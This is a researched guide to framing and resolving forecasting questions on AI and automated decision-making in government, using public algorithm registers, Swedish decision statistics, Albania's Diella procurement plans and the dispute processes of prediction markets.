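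A similar deadline appears to have affected the Dutch register. Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows that the register grew by 40 per cent, from 1,034 entries in July 2025 to 1,450 in early June 2026. It gained 81 entries in December, just before the ministries' deadline, and only 34 in January. The dashboard also counts 41 high-risk AI systems, 653 "impactful" algorithms and 757 others, which add up to 1,451, one more than the overall total. A question should specify which figure to use, although the difference matters only if a threshold falls exactly there.

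Public bodies also decide what counts as one algorithm. The Dutch tax office had 84 impactful algorithms, according to a June 2025 document sent to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. By then it had dealt with 39 of them, grouping some together, and had published 35 entries.

*Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 systems in Canada's register and found that 44 per cent were in development and 39 per cent, or about 160, were in production. Using the register's total as the number of systems in use therefore overstates it by a factor of about two and a half.

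### What entries reveal about the human role

UK records are the most useful of the three for finding out whether a person decides, because departments have to describe human oversight and the decision process. A count of records doesn't distinguish tools that assist a decision from tools that fully automate it, because both have "significant influence". But 136 records are few enough for a panel to read, so forecasters could predict how many records, on a given date, will describe a tool that decides individual cases without an official. The panel would rely on the departments' own descriptions, and it would still not know how many cases each tool decides.

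Dutch entries also have a field for human intervention, but the descriptions vary in quality. Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) reports that the central government's audit service examined 37 entries from ten national bodies. Administrative details were nearly always in order, but fields that needed an explanation usually did not follow the register's standard, and an outsider could not understand a third of the entries. In the field for weighing an algorithm's advantages and disadvantages, the bodies listed almost only advantages. The field for impact assessments was blank in two thirds of the entries.

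Canada's register has columns for a system's users, status, capabilities, data and results, but none for what officials do with its output. One system identifies unemployment insurance cases in which a recalculation would change nothing. From the description that Das and colleagues quote, a reader can't tell whether staff skip those cases, which would mean the model in effect decides them, or check each one and use the model only to sort their work. Das and colleagues argue that the register presents AI as reliable equipment and leaves out the judgement that people need to use it. They also found that 86 per cent of the systems are for internal use, which suggests that only a minority deal with the public, although an internal tool can still influence a decision about someone outside government.

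Impact assessments are more relevant to Canadian decisions because they apply specifically to automated decision systems. But agencies complete them mainly in advance, so they are better evidence of what an agency planned than of what its staff do five years later.

### Missing systems

A system's absence from a register doesn't prove that the government isn't using it. Murray told Parliament in 2026 that no single reporting mechanism counts every AI tool in use across UK departments. Departments can also withhold details they could refuse to release under freedom of information law and, in rare cases, a whole record.

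Half of the ten Dutch bodies in the audit had no process for registering algorithms they had bought from suppliers, and two called this a blind spot. It wasn't always clear whether the developer or the user should register an algorithm. Participation is also voluntary for local government, so similar places can have very different numbers of entries. Amsterdam has 69 and Utrecht 45, while Maastricht and Zwolle have joined the register without publishing any, which doesn't show that they use no algorithms.

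The Dutch benefits office, for example, has used an algorithm since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay large amounts of childcare benefit, so that it can offer them personal help. More than 1,800 parents had accepted by June 2024, and the office found most of them through the algorithm. Yet the algorithm was still not in the register on 5 December 2026, according to Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026), although the finance ministry had planned for the office to register its algorithms that year. A forecasting question about whether the office selects parents by algorithm would therefore resolve incorrectly if it relied on the register.

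Canada's register has the largest visible gap, since it covers only 42 of more than 200 federal organisations. It may also change substantially before 2030. Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, stresses that neither the form nor the content of the trial version is meant to be final. The Government of Canada's (2025) dataset page lists the update frequency as "not planned", although the launch announcement promised regular updates to an improved version. The government finished consulting the public in March 2026 and expected to publish a summary of the responses that autumn, according to its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. A question about Canada should therefore wait for the new version or treat the 2025 file as a snapshot.

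Under the AI Act, the EU database will list systems used in law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control in a section closed to the public. Forecasters who want to know whether software decides visa applications will therefore need another source.

### Decisions without an official in Sweden

Decision statistics avoid many of these problems because they count cases. In its audit Swedish National Audit Office's *Automated decision-making in public administration* (2020), the office asked state agencies how many decisions they had made about individuals and companies in 2019, and how many of them were fully automated. Thirteen agencies answered:

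| How the agencies made the decision | Decisions in 2019 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully automated | 121 million | 82% |
| In a process with some automation, but not fully automated | 16 million | 11% |
| Outside any automated process | 11 million | 7% |
| Total | 148 million | 100% |

The audit found that none of these decisions used AI. Swedish agencies have automated decisions since the 1970s, and the agencies that the auditors examined said that translating legislation into machine code was critical to getting such decisions right. The default definition includes this kind of fixed-rule automation, but a question about learned models excludes it.

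The overall share depends heavily on a few large agencies. The three that run the programmes the auditors examined closely (parental benefit, personal income tax and learner drivers' permits) made 80 per cent of all the automated decisions, or about 97 million, leaving about 24 million for the other ten. If those ten had made all 27 million of the decisions that were not fully automated, their automated share would have been only 47 per cent. The real figure is probably higher, since some of the 27 million must have come from the three large agencies. The auditors suggested, for example, that the transport agency could automate more of its work on learner drivers' permits. Even so, the group's 82 per cent share doesn't mean that a typical agency had automated more than half of its decisions.

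The agencies also reported these figures themselves, and the figures cover only agencies that replied. They include decisions of all kinds, while the default definition counts only first decisions of listed types. The auditors found that the three large agencies did little to check whether their fully automated decisions were correct, so a high share of automated decisions is not evidence that the decisions were good.

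An audit may not be repeated in time to resolve a question about 2030, so the question writer can ask the agencies for their 2025 figures before forecasting opens. An agency that can produce the 2025 figure from its case system can probably produce the 2030 one too, and its reply would settle the counting method. If an agency can't produce the figure, the question writer will find out before anyone spends time on a forecast.

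The absence of AI in 2019 may not last either. Hentschel Lund (2024), in the law thesis *Automatiserat beslutsfattande inom offentlig förvaltning*, reports that the Swedish Social Insurance Agency uses machine learning to review claims from parents who stay at home with a sick child and flag possible fraud to officials. If such a model sent 5 per cent of claims to an official and an automated system paid the other 95 per cent under fixed rules, each of those payments would still depend on the model not having stopped it. A question limited to learned models could then put the AI share at zero or at 95 per cent, depending on whether letting a claim through counts as deciding it. The question writer needs to choose between these definitions before forecasting opens.

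### When the threshold is already in the past

If "AI" means any software, the Swedish figures for 2019 nearly meet the running claim's wording, so we would learn very little about recent AI from a "yes" for Sweden in 2030. Swedish agencies were already letting software issue decisions by the million in 2019, which weakens a common reason for dismissing the claim, that agencies would never allow this. It is still uncertain whether AI will take over the cases that fixed rules couldn't handle.

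A better question about Sweden would therefore be about the decisions that still involve officials. If the 13 agencies automated half of the 27 million decisions that were not fully automated in 2019, their automated share would rise only from 82 to 91 per cent, but the number of decisions involving officials would fall by half. The question could be whether that number will fall below 13.5 million, after adjusting for changes in the total caseload. Another option is to choose programmes in which officials still make most decisions in the base year.

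Past rates of change also help in setting a probability. Even if the share had been zero in the 1970s, it would have needed to rise by an average of only about two percentage points a year to reach 82 per cent by 2019. This average is a poor guide to any individual programme, because programmes can change much faster when an agency replaces its computer system.

### Surveys of officials

Surveys can cover countries that publish neither a register nor decision statistics. They can also cover things administrative records leave out, such as whether caseworkers feel free to reject a recommendation. But asking officials for their impressions produces weaker evidence than asking agencies to look up a number, as the Swedish auditors did.

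Officials answering a survey may not know what software their organisation uses. The Dutch bodies with no process for registering bought-in algorithms, for example, would struggle to give a complete count. One official may also count a fixed-rule benefits system as AI while another counts only chatbots. In international surveys, such as those the OECD sends to governments, a single reply may represent hundreds of agencies. Its writer may also work for the ministry that promotes digital projects, and so have a reason to describe them favourably.

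Non-response can distort the results even when every answer is accurate. Suppose a survey goes to 100 agencies, 40 reply, and 30 of those use AI in decisions about individuals. The reported share would be 75 per cent, but the true share could be anywhere from 30 per cent, if none of the agencies that did not reply uses AI in this way, to 90 per cent, if all of them do. Agencies with an AI project to describe are probably more likely to reply, which would make the reported share too high.

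An agency that accurately answers yes to "Do you use AI in decisions?" may use it in only one decision. A forecasting question based on a survey should therefore be about the published result, for example whether more than half of respondents will report using AI, and should specify the survey's wording and the group surveyed. Changes between two editions of a survey are easier to interpret if the same agencies answered both.

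### Ranking the sources

The ranking puts first the sources that can settle something close to the running claim. A source lower down may be easier to use.

| Rank | Source | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decision statistics from agencies or auditors | The share of decisions in a named programme and year that took effect without an official | Whether fixed rules or learned models decided, unless the publisher separates them |
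| 2 | UK transparency records | Whether a department describes a tool as deciding cases alone | How many cases the tool decides |
| 3 | US federal inventory | The number of systems that agencies list as deployed or high-impact | How much work the systems do |
| 4 | Canadian impact assessments | What effects an agency expected from a decision system | What happened after deployment |
| 5 | Dutch Algorithm Register | Whether a public body has registered a particular algorithm | Whether unregistered algorithms are in use |
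| 6 | Surveys of officials | What respondents report about their use of AI | What the systems actually decide |
| 7 | Canadian AI register | Which systems the government listed in November 2025 | Any change since then, until a new edition appears |
| 8 | EU high-risk database | Nothing until it opens | Most policing, asylum and border systems, even after it opens |

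## Writing the resolution criteria

Even with a good source, a question can resolve the wrong way if its wording leaves gaps. The question writer has to close them before forecasting opens. Metaculus strongly discourages later changes because they can change the question that earlier forecasters answered.

### Drafting in order

Metaculus publishes guidelines for people who write questions and a checklist for the moderators who approve them. The steps below apply both documents to one example, whether software will make most first decisions on unemployment benefit in 2030.

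1. Write a title that matches the criteria. "Will AI decide who gets unemployment benefit?" claims more than criteria that count every decision made without an official, and some forecasters will read only the title. "Will more than half of first decisions on unemployment benefit be fully automated in 2030?" is duller but accurate. Metaculus advises removing any complicating detail that doesn't make the question more insightful. The rest can go in the fine print.
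2. Define the terms inside the question. Linking to another question's definitions saves space, but Metaculus prefers authors to repeat the wording, since forecasters who read it again may notice an ambiguity.
3. Name the source, the edition and the column, and specify whether the question is about the source or about the world. Metaculus assumes that forecasters are predicting the true answer unless the author stresses otherwise. If auditors later found that the ministry had miscounted, their figure would settle a question about the true share, but not one about what the ministry will report.
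4. Give exact dates and a time zone. The question needs a period for the decisions, a closing time for forecasts and a time at which the resolver will consult the source.
5. List the edge cases and give the answer for each. The ministry might merge two benefits, approve claims in batches or report exactly 50 per cent.
6. Name a fallback source, such as the national auditor, in case the ministry stops publishing the figure.
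7. Decide what happens if nobody publishes anything. The question can resolve "no", or the resolver can annul it.

When the figure needed to resolve a question is not published, resolving to "no" makes sense if a "yes" would almost certainly have become public. If the missing figure is no evidence either way, annulling the question is safer, but it can distort forecasters' records. For example, if ministries tend to stop publishing the share of decisions they automate once it becomes embarrassingly high, the remaining questions would mostly be about ministries with low shares, and forecasters who expected little automation would look more accurate than they are.

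Relative dates quickly cause confusion. Albania plans to use AI in public procurement, which is how public bodies buy goods and services. The headline of the government's report, Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*, gives the economy minister's target as "next autumn", while the text gives it as the autumn of next year. In the headline of Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* on 7 October 2026, the same minister promised a start "within autumn". Readers of one headline could reasonably expect the system a year later than readers of the other.

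Metaculus also warns against questions that depend on somebody saying particular words. Public figures under pressure to make a statement often soften it, and forecasters then argue about whether the softer version counts. "Will the minister admit that software decides most claims?" would have this problem. Formal wording with a fixed meaning, such as an official declaration that a law has entered into force, is an exception.

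### The fifteen-minute rule

Metaculus rejects any question that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless it is important enough to justify the effort. The two questions about the US federal inventory meet this limit easily, since the resolver only has to download a file and count rows.

Many questions closer to the running claim fail the rule. Reading the 136 British transparency records at three minutes each would take almost seven hours. Asking 13 Swedish agencies how many decisions they automated could take weeks, and the planted-error test also needs the agency's cooperation. The rule therefore favours questions about lists of systems over questions about who makes decisions.

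An author can often meet the limit by having someone else do the work. Metaculus accepts third-party publications as sources, so a panel of auditors could read the records and publish one number by a stated date for the resolver to look up. Someone would have to pay the panel, and the criteria would need a fallback in case it never reports. The running claim is important enough that its author could also ask for an exception to the limit.

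### Detailed rules or a stated intent

An author can try to write a rule for every case in advance, or can state what the question is meant to find out and let the resolver use that aim to decide unexpected cases.

Detailed rules make it easier to predict how a question will be resolved. A small group of like-minded people can rely on a shared understanding of the question's aim. Forecasters on a public platform are mostly strangers with only the text to go on, and an aim that seems obvious to one may not occur to another. If they think the platform changed a question's terms midway, they may stop trusting its other questions too.

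A clear rule can still resolve a question in a way nobody intended. Suppose the question is whether parliament will pass Bill 42, which would let software refuse benefits. If parliament puts the same clause in the budget instead, the question resolves "no" even though the change has happened. Asking about "a law that lets software refuse benefits" would avoid this, but forecasters might then disagree about whether a law that covers only housing benefit counts.

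In 2006, traders on the betting exchange TradeSports bet on whether North Korea would launch a missile that left its airspace. The rules named the US Department of Defense as the source. North Korea launched missiles, but the department would not confirm that any had left the country's airspace, so the exchange followed its rules and settled the bet as "no". Traders who had correctly predicted the launch lost money.

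Rules for edge cases can make a question worse. The rule "If the ministry changes its method, the last figure under the old method counts" is unambiguous, but it could resolve a question about 2030 with a figure from 2027. This risk grows with the time horizon because the question's author has to anticipate more years of change.

One compromise is to follow clear wording even when the result is awkward, and to use the question's intent only when the wording is ambiguous. But people disagree about what is clear. Suppose an AI agent logs in under an official's account and presses "approve". One forecaster would argue that the official acted, because the record shows the official's name, while another would find it obvious that no official did. A sentence in the question such as "The aim is to count decisions that no person considered" would settle the dispute in the second forecaster's favor.

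Questions about government in 2030 probably work best with strict rules for the period, the source and the unit of counting, which the question writer can fix today, and a statement of intent to cover working practices that don't exist yet. The intent has to be in the text from the start, because if the resolver supplies it afterwards, forecasters have to predict the resolver's opinion as well as the event.

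### Albania's 95 per cent

A claim by Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, seems much easier to check than "AI will run most routine governance" because it includes a percentage and a year. Rama described a "95% AI-based" model of procurement to the UN General Assembly at its 79th session, which opened in September 2024, according to IntelliNews' *Albania plans AI-driven public procurement*. A2 CNN's *From zero capacity, procurement with 360-degree artificial intelligence* (2025) quotes him in March 2025 promising a system "without human contact in 95% of the process", which he hoped would be ready to operate by the end of 2026.

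Tirfax News reported the March speech as a plan for 95 per cent of the process to be "AI-powered by 2026", and quoted Rama as expecting the system to be fully operational by the end of that year. The change in wording matters because a company can upload its bid to an ordinary website without any human contact or AI.

In September 2025 Rama went further and presented Diella, until then a virtual assistant, as a minister. Dawn reported that it would make all decisions on public tenders, in which companies bid for government contracts. At a conference in Berlin in October, Rama still gave 2026 as the target for the procurement system, according to Periskopi's *Rama* (2025).

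A hurried author might have turned this into the question **"Will 95 per cent of Albanian public procurement be AI-powered by 2026?"** If Albania had a partly working system, nearly every word could support either answer:

| Wording | A reading that favours "yes" | A reading that favours "no" |
|---|---|---|
| "95 per cent" | Software does 19 of the 20 steps in a tender | Software handles 95 of every 100 tenders from start to finish |
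| "Public procurement" | Tenders run by the central purchasing body | Purchases by every ministry and town hall |
| "Be" | The system is ready to operate | Public bodies use it every day |
| "AI-powered" | AI drafts documents for a committee | AI chooses the winner |
| "By 2026" | By the last day of 2026 | Before 2026 begins |

The first row is the most serious problem. If a tender has 20 steps and a committee of officials takes only the last one, choosing the winner, then software does 95 per cent of the process without making any awards. Rama's percentage could therefore come true even if people kept every decision that a corrupt official would want to influence. Euronews Albania's *Rama* reports a speech in which he described the planned system as both fully AI-based and designed to assist government decision-making.

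Naming Diella in the question would also invite disputes over whether it is part of the government. A supporter could point out that parliament approved the cabinet's programme in September 2025, with 82 votes out of 140 and the opposition boycotting (Fortune, 2025). A critic could cite AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade*, which describes Diella as not really part of the government. A decree of 19 September made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual Ministry" named after Diella. The software might also have a different name by the time it makes any decisions. Brojka (2026), in *AI in Public Procurement in Albania*, understands that AKSHI, the national IT agency, will buy a separate AI system for procurement.

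A better question drops the name and the title of minister, and asks who chooses the winners. An author could have opened this one in October 2025:

> **Will AI choose the winners of at least 50 Albanian public tenders in 2026 without an official deciding the award?** The question resolves yes if an AI system chose the winner, and no official acted on the bids or the award, in at least 50 awards under Law 162/2020 on public procurement that took effect between 00:00 on January 1, 2026 and 23:59 on December 31, 2026 (UTC+1). An AI system is software in which an algorithm estimated from data at least some of the weights that determine the choice, whatever the software is called. An official acts on a tender by scoring a bid, changing or approving a ranking, or confirming the winner, but not by writing the tender documents beforehand or signing the contract afterwards. The resolver uses figures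 for 2026 that the Public Procurement Agency has published by 12:00 UTC on September 30, 2027, or, if there are none, the European Commission's 2027 report on Albania. If neither source reports at least 50 such awards by December 31, 2027, the question resolves no. A tender divided into several lots counts once, and an award that a court later cancels still counts. Trials that lead to no contract do not count, and neither do electronic auctions in which a fixed formula picks the lowest price. The question is meant to find out whether software has taken over the choice of winners, and the resolver applies this aim to any case the wording leaves open. Forecasts close at 23:59 UTC on December 31, 2025.

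The threshold of 50 is based on the scale of Albanian procurement. A speech published by the Albanian Council of Ministers mentions thousands of procurements a year. According to Scan TV's *Rama*, the central purchasing body ran over 1,000 procedures in its first two years, or roughly 500 a year. Fifty awards would be about a tenth of that body's annual total, which is too many for a publicity event but far fewer than Rama promised. A "no" resolution would therefore refute the claim about all tenders, but a "yes" would not confirm it.

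Silence counts as "no" because the government has publicised its AI plans at every opportunity and is very unlikely to keep 50 such awards quiet. The electronic auctions need their own rule because software could pick the winner by comparing prices, without any AI. The default definition covers all automation, so those auctions would count under it, but Rama's claim was about AI.

Forecasters in 2025 already had a legal reason to give a low probability, because choosing the winner of a tender is not among the four uses of AI that Brojka says the amendments from 2024 provide for. Those uses are helping to draft tender documents, supporting digital auctions and a related purchasing system, freezing and unfreezing tenders after complaints, and monitoring contracts.

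### What Diella was deciding by late 2026

By late 2026 Diella was not awarding any tenders, because the government had not yet built the procurement system. On 17 November Rama announced that work on it was ready to begin, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella would draw on more than 40 public registers, so companies would no longer have to collect paperwork. It would also oversee the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids. But the government wrote in its summary that humans will still make the decisions.

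Rama repeated this in remarks quoted in Gazeta Shqip's *Pas Diellës vjen Gjoni* and added that losing bidders would be able to check the process by hand. He also announced a second avatar, Gjoni, which is another reason to keep names out of the criteria.

The question above can't resolve before September 2027, but it is clearly heading for "no". The hurried version would probably resolve "no" as well, since a system that doesn't exist fails on almost every reading. Its vagueness would matter more in 2028 or 2029, when the system may be partly working. Officials may also have stopped giving a percentage by then. In another government text, the Media and Information Agency's *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement*, Rama speaks of AI in "a very large portion of the process", which nobody could check.

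A resolver should also be careful about who supplies the figures. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (September 2026) reported that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over alleged bid-rigging. This is a good reason not to make that agency the only source for a question about tenders, although the investigation doesn't show that anyone misused the software.

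### Thresholds, numbers and dates

The word "most" makes 50 per cent the natural threshold for the running claim, but a particular question may need a different one. Swedish agencies had passed 50 per cent by 2019, and Albania was still far below it in 2026. Crossing that threshold also often changes nothing important. Where software only grants applications and officials make every refusal, asking whether software will issue even 1 per cent of refusals without an official might be more informative than asking whether it will make half of all decisions.

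A single threshold also discards information and can reward the worse forecast. Suppose Ana expects software to make about 45 per cent of an agency's decisions, Ben expects about 5 per cent, and the true figure is 44 per cent. If the question was whether the share would exceed 50 per cent, Ben would probably score better, even though Ana's estimate was much closer.

| Will the share be above … ? | Ana's probability | Ben's probability | Answer |
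|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 0.95 | 0.20 | Yes |
| 25 per cent | 0.80 | 0.08 | Yes |
| 50 per cent | 0.40 | 0.02 | No |
| 75 per cent | 0.10 | 0.01 | No |

On the 50 per cent question alone, Ana's Brier score is 0.16 and Ben's is 0.0004, so Ben looks far better even though Ana was almost exactly right. Over all four questions, Ana averages 0.05 and Ben 0.37.

When a source publishes an exact figure, it is usually best to ask forecasters for the number. Metaculus asks question writers to set a range that will very likely contain the answer but is no wider than necessary, and to leave an end open if there is even a small chance that the answer will fall beyond it. A percentage has natural limits at 0 and 100, but a count of tenders needs an open upper end. For sums of money a decade or more away, Metaculus generally prefers figures adjusted for inflation. If officials will only publish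 words such as "the majority", the source can at most resolve a question about whether the number passes a threshold.

Asking for a date works better than asking a yes-or-no question when an event is likely to happen eventually but its schedule keeps slipping. In March 2025 Rama's target was about 22 months away. Sixteen months later, Gazeta Tema's *AI procurement system could be tested next year, PM says* (2026) reported that he expected a first test in 2027 and possible use from 2028, which was still 18 months away. A yes-or-no question about 2026 will show that Rama missed his first target, but not whether the system is two years late or will never arrive. Asking "When will AI first have chosen the winners of 50 Albanian tenders in a calendar year?" would distinguish between the two. The range of answers needs an open upper end, "not before 2035", so that forecasters can allow for the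 possibility that it never happens.

### Questions that tempt someone to stage the event

Some forecasters can cause the events they are predicting. On the prediction market Polymarket, people once bet on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week, and deleted tweets lowered the count. According to one trader, someone paid Soulja Boy during a livestream and offered him more if he deleted tweets. He did, and several people made over $10,000.

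An institution may want to stage a qualifying event even when nobody is betting. If the question about Albania had required only one tender, the government could have publicly let software choose a supplier for a minor purchase, such as printer paper. Brojka describes the announcements about Diella and AI in procurement as political communication, bordering on public relations, and a well-known forecasting question would give such announcements another audience. Requiring 50 awards makes staging harder, and a minimum total value would make it harder still. Question writers can also use an average over a full year, which is harder to fake than a single day's figure.

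Some staged events would do real harm. Metaculus advises question writers to imagine stakes high enough for someone to interfere, and to avoid questions where the interference would be illegal or harmful, with exceptions for matters of wide public interest. "Will a software error stop benefit payments to 10,000 people in 2027?" fails this test, because an employee with access to the system could cause the error. Asking instead how many wrongly stopped payments the national auditor will report for 2027 doesn't remove the temptation, but one employee would find it harder to change a yearly total enough to affect the result. If there is prize money, the organisers should also exclude anyone who works on the system.

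## Deciding the outcome and handling disputes

Most questions resolve without anyone objecting. On Polymarket, people trade shares that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) found disputes in 558 of 140,582 Polymarket events, or 0.4 per cent. But people had traded $972 million on the disputed events. A question about whether software "decided" a case also leaves more room for disagreement than most.

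### Platform staff

On Metaculus, an administrator reads the criteria, consults the source and enters the answer. If the source has disappeared or become inadequate, the administrators look for an equivalent, unless the question's text forbids it. The main requirement is staff time. Bosse and colleagues hired an expert forecaster to resolve 100 questions carefully, and each took an average of 13 minutes, even with help from AI.

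Metaculus has two labels for questions that it closes without an answer or a score. It calls a question "ambiguous" when what happened is unclear. For example, a question about the share of a ministry's benefit decisions made by software would be ambiguous if the ministry reported 55 per cent, an auditor reported 45 per cent and nobody could tell which was right. "Annulled" means that what happened is clear but the question is flawed, for example because the ministry abolished the benefit in 2028 and the criteria don't cover that.

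Bosse and colleagues put the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8 per cent. This figure presumably includes older questions marked "ambiguous", since the platform had no separate label for annulled questions until April 2023. At that rate, about one in a set of 12 questions about the running claim can be expected to be annulled. The rate could well be higher for questions about 2030 because of the longer horizon.

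A common reason questions fail is a hidden assumption that turns out to be false. One Metaculus question asked whether Facebook would introduce a feature to explain its news feed recommendations before 2026. The author didn't know that Facebook had done so before the question opened, and the question resolved as ambiguous. A question about whether software will make most decisions at a Swedish agency could easily fail the same way.

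Metaculus sometimes changes a resolution that was wrong given the information available at the time. But it demands stronger evidence from people who complain about unclear criteria only after a question has closed. Forecasters should therefore point out unclear criteria while the question is still open.

### The question's author

On Manifold, a site where people bet play money, the person who writes a question usually resolves it. This takes almost no work, so people can ask about anything, including their friends' plans. But when a question is vague, traders end up predicting the writer's opinion.

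In September 2022, for example, a Manifold market asked how much of Petrov Day would pass before someone used a "big red button" to take down the front page of LessWrong, an online forum. The button was part of the forum's yearly commemoration of a Soviet officer who helped avert nuclear war. Somebody pressed it within a few hours and the page went down, apparently because a bug had let an unauthorised user in. After seeing this, one trader bet on an answer of about 10 per cent. The market's creator then decided that the press didn't count and kept the market open, and the price rose to around 30 per cent. The creator eventually cancelled the market, and everyone got their play money back.

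An engineer at Manifold has since agreed that subjective resolution works for bets among friends but not for questions with a wider audience. It would work even less well for a question a government asks about its own use of AI.

### An exchange that judges its own contracts

Kalshi is an American exchange, regulated by the federal Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), where people trade contracts on events for real money. Each contract names a source, such as a sports league or a statistical office. After the contract expires, Kalshi's staff check the source and declare the outcome. According to Kalshi's *Market Outcomes*, this takes from one hour to more than twelve, depending mostly on when the data arrive.

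If the outcome is unclear, a committee of Kalshi's board can decide it, or the exchange can pay each side the last traded price of its shares. Shepstone (2026), in *How Kalshi and Polymarket Settle Event Contracts (and Disputes)*, notes that traders have no independent body to appeal to. Kalshi's contract terms let the exchange start a review "at its sole discretion". The process is quick and makes clear who is responsible, but it needs staff for every market. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) argues that this process could not handle the thousands of simultaneous markets on decentralised platforms.

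Some of Kalshi's grading errors are simple mistakes. In January 2026 it wrongly graded several markets on how many games American football teams would win. At first it only refunded people who had bet correctly, without paying their winnings. *Why Wasn't Kalshi Paying Traders That Won NFL Futures Bets?* reports that Kalshi paid the full $1 a share after an online complaint drew more than a million views.

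Other disputes come from the wording. In February 2026, Kalshi and Polymarket both had markets on whether the rapper Cardi B would perform in the Super Bowl halftime show. She appeared on stage, danced and seemed to mouth some lyrics. Under Kalshi's rules, singing and dancing counted as a performance, but dancing in the background did not. Kalshi judged the outcome unclear and paid the last traded prices, $0.26 for a "yes" share and $0.74 for a "no". Polymarket, whose rules relied partly on credible media reports, paid $1 for "yes". By Shepstone's figures, people had traded $47.3 million on Kalshi's halftime market and over $10 million on Polymarket's. Fortune (2026) reported that at least one Kalshi trader complained to the CFTC, and that some Polymarket users were unhappy too.

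Bloomberg's *Kalshi, Polymarket Diverge on Handling of Iran War Predictions* (2026) describes Kalshi's payment as essentially a refund, but a trader who had paid $0.60 for a "yes" share would have lost $0.34. Paying the last price is a poor model for forecasting questions because it treats the crowd's forecast as the answer, so the forecaster who agreed most closely with the crowd would get the best score. If nobody can establish the outcome, it is better to close the question without scoring it.

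A clear rule can also cause a dispute if people overlook it. Kalshi's rules for a market about Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, said that if he died, Kalshi would pay the last price before his death. Kalshi applied this rule after Khamenei was killed at the end of February 2026, but holders of "yes" shares had expected $1 a share. DeFi Rate's *Kalshi Codifies Death Settlement Rule in CFTC Filing Amid Iran Market Backlash* puts the trading volume at about $21.7 million, while the title of *Kalshi Faces Class Action Over $54M Khamenei Market* puts it at $54 million. The latter article reports that two traders sued, saying that Kalshi had not disclosed the clause adequately. In a statement quoted in *One Final(?) Look At Iran Prediction Markets*, Kalshi maintained that the rules were clear, but said it had reimbursed all fees and net losses because traders had not found the rules prominent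 enough.

### Votes by token holders

Polymarket's international site leaves most decisions to outsiders, through a system called UMA. On its American site, staff decide. Shepstone describes the international process:

1. Anyone can propose an answer by putting down a $750 bond.
2. If nobody objects within two hours, the answer stands.
3. A first objection cancels the proposal, and somebody has to make a new one.
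4. A second objection sends the question to a vote among people who hold UMA's digital tokens. The vote takes 48 to 96 hours, and more tokens mean more votes. Voters keep their choices hidden until everyone has voted, and can lose some of their tokens if they vote against the majority.

Shepstone estimates that about 98.5 per cent of markets settle without a vote. Many objections are routine. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that people raised more than half of them because somebody had proposed an answer before the time stated in the market's rules.

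The more serious weakness is that voters can profit from a false answer. Once the truth is clear, shares in the wrong answer become almost worthless. Someone could buy a million of them at two cents each, for $20,000, and receive $1 million if the vote went the wrong way. UMA penalises voters who disagree with the majority, so a voter who helps a false answer win pays no direct penalty.

In March 2025, Polymarket had a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a mineral deal with the United States before April, on which people had traded about $7 million. No qualifying agreement existed, but token holders voted to settle the market as "yes". Shepstone reports that one holder cast 5 million tokens through three accounts, an estimated quarter of the vote. If so, about 20 million tokens were cast, and just over 10 million were enough to decide the outcome. Polymarket called the situation "unprecedented"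 but gave no refunds, although *Money* reports that it sometimes compensates users when a market resolves incorrectly.

Even without manipulation, voters can disagree about what ordinary words mean. When President Volodymyr Zelenskyy of Ukraine wore a dark jacket, shirt and trousers to a NATO summit in June 2025, traders disagreed about whether this was a suit. The token holders ruled that it wasn't. Shepstone puts the trading volume at about $14 million, while Wen and colleagues put it at more than $200 million. In 2026, traders argued over whether an announced agreement between the United States and Iran was a "permanent peace deal". Finance Magnates' *Inside the Prediction Markets* puts the volume in those markets at more than $345 million. The phrase "decided by AI" would probably cause at least as much disagreement.

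Liu and colleagues propose letting anyone who thinks a vote was wrong pay a bond to appeal to a more trusted reviewer, who could take the stake of voters who backed a false answer. The stake needed to control a vote would have to be at least as large as the possible gain from cheating. In simulations based on past Polymarket and UMA data, 99 per cent of the markets that met this condition needed no more than about $120 in voter rewards under the paper's baseline costs. But the proposal assumes that each market has a correct answer, and a question with undefined terms may not have one.

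### Language models

Bosse and colleagues built a language-model system that drafted 14,073 questions from 2,500 texts, mostly news articles. Other models filtered these down to 1,499, all about events in the last months of 2025. In January 2026, three AI agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro searched the web and resolved the questions. If they disagreed, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 also gave an answer. The system resolved 436 questions as "yes" and 1,058 as "no", and annulled five.

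The expert forecaster checked 100 questions and found four errors. The system had swapped "yes" and "no" on two questions, once in each direction, and should have annulled two others. The paper estimates the error rate at 4.9 per cent, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 9.8. The estimate is above 4 per cent because the calculation adds one imaginary error and one imaginary correct resolution to the sample, giving 5/102. The paper uses the same method to estimate that 3.9 per cent of the questions deserved annulment, about half the historical rate on Metaculus.

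At a rate of 3.9 per cent, the system should have annulled about 58 of the 1,499 questions, but it annulled five. The three Gemini agents would have annulled none. They tended to accept snippets from search results without checking whether the criteria allowed that source. This is a serious fault for questions about government, because the figures needed to resolve them are often missing.

The agents also struggled with databases that have to be searched through a form, with long PDFs, and with confirming that something obscure had not happened. For example, the Gemini agents wrongly answered a question about whether the US Treasury would add at least five people or organisations connected with Venezuela to its sanctions list, because they took a lack of search results as evidence that it hadn't. A question about how many permits a ministry's software issued would raise similar problems.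 The models in the study date from late 2025, so newer ones probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they still can't look up a figure that nobody has published.

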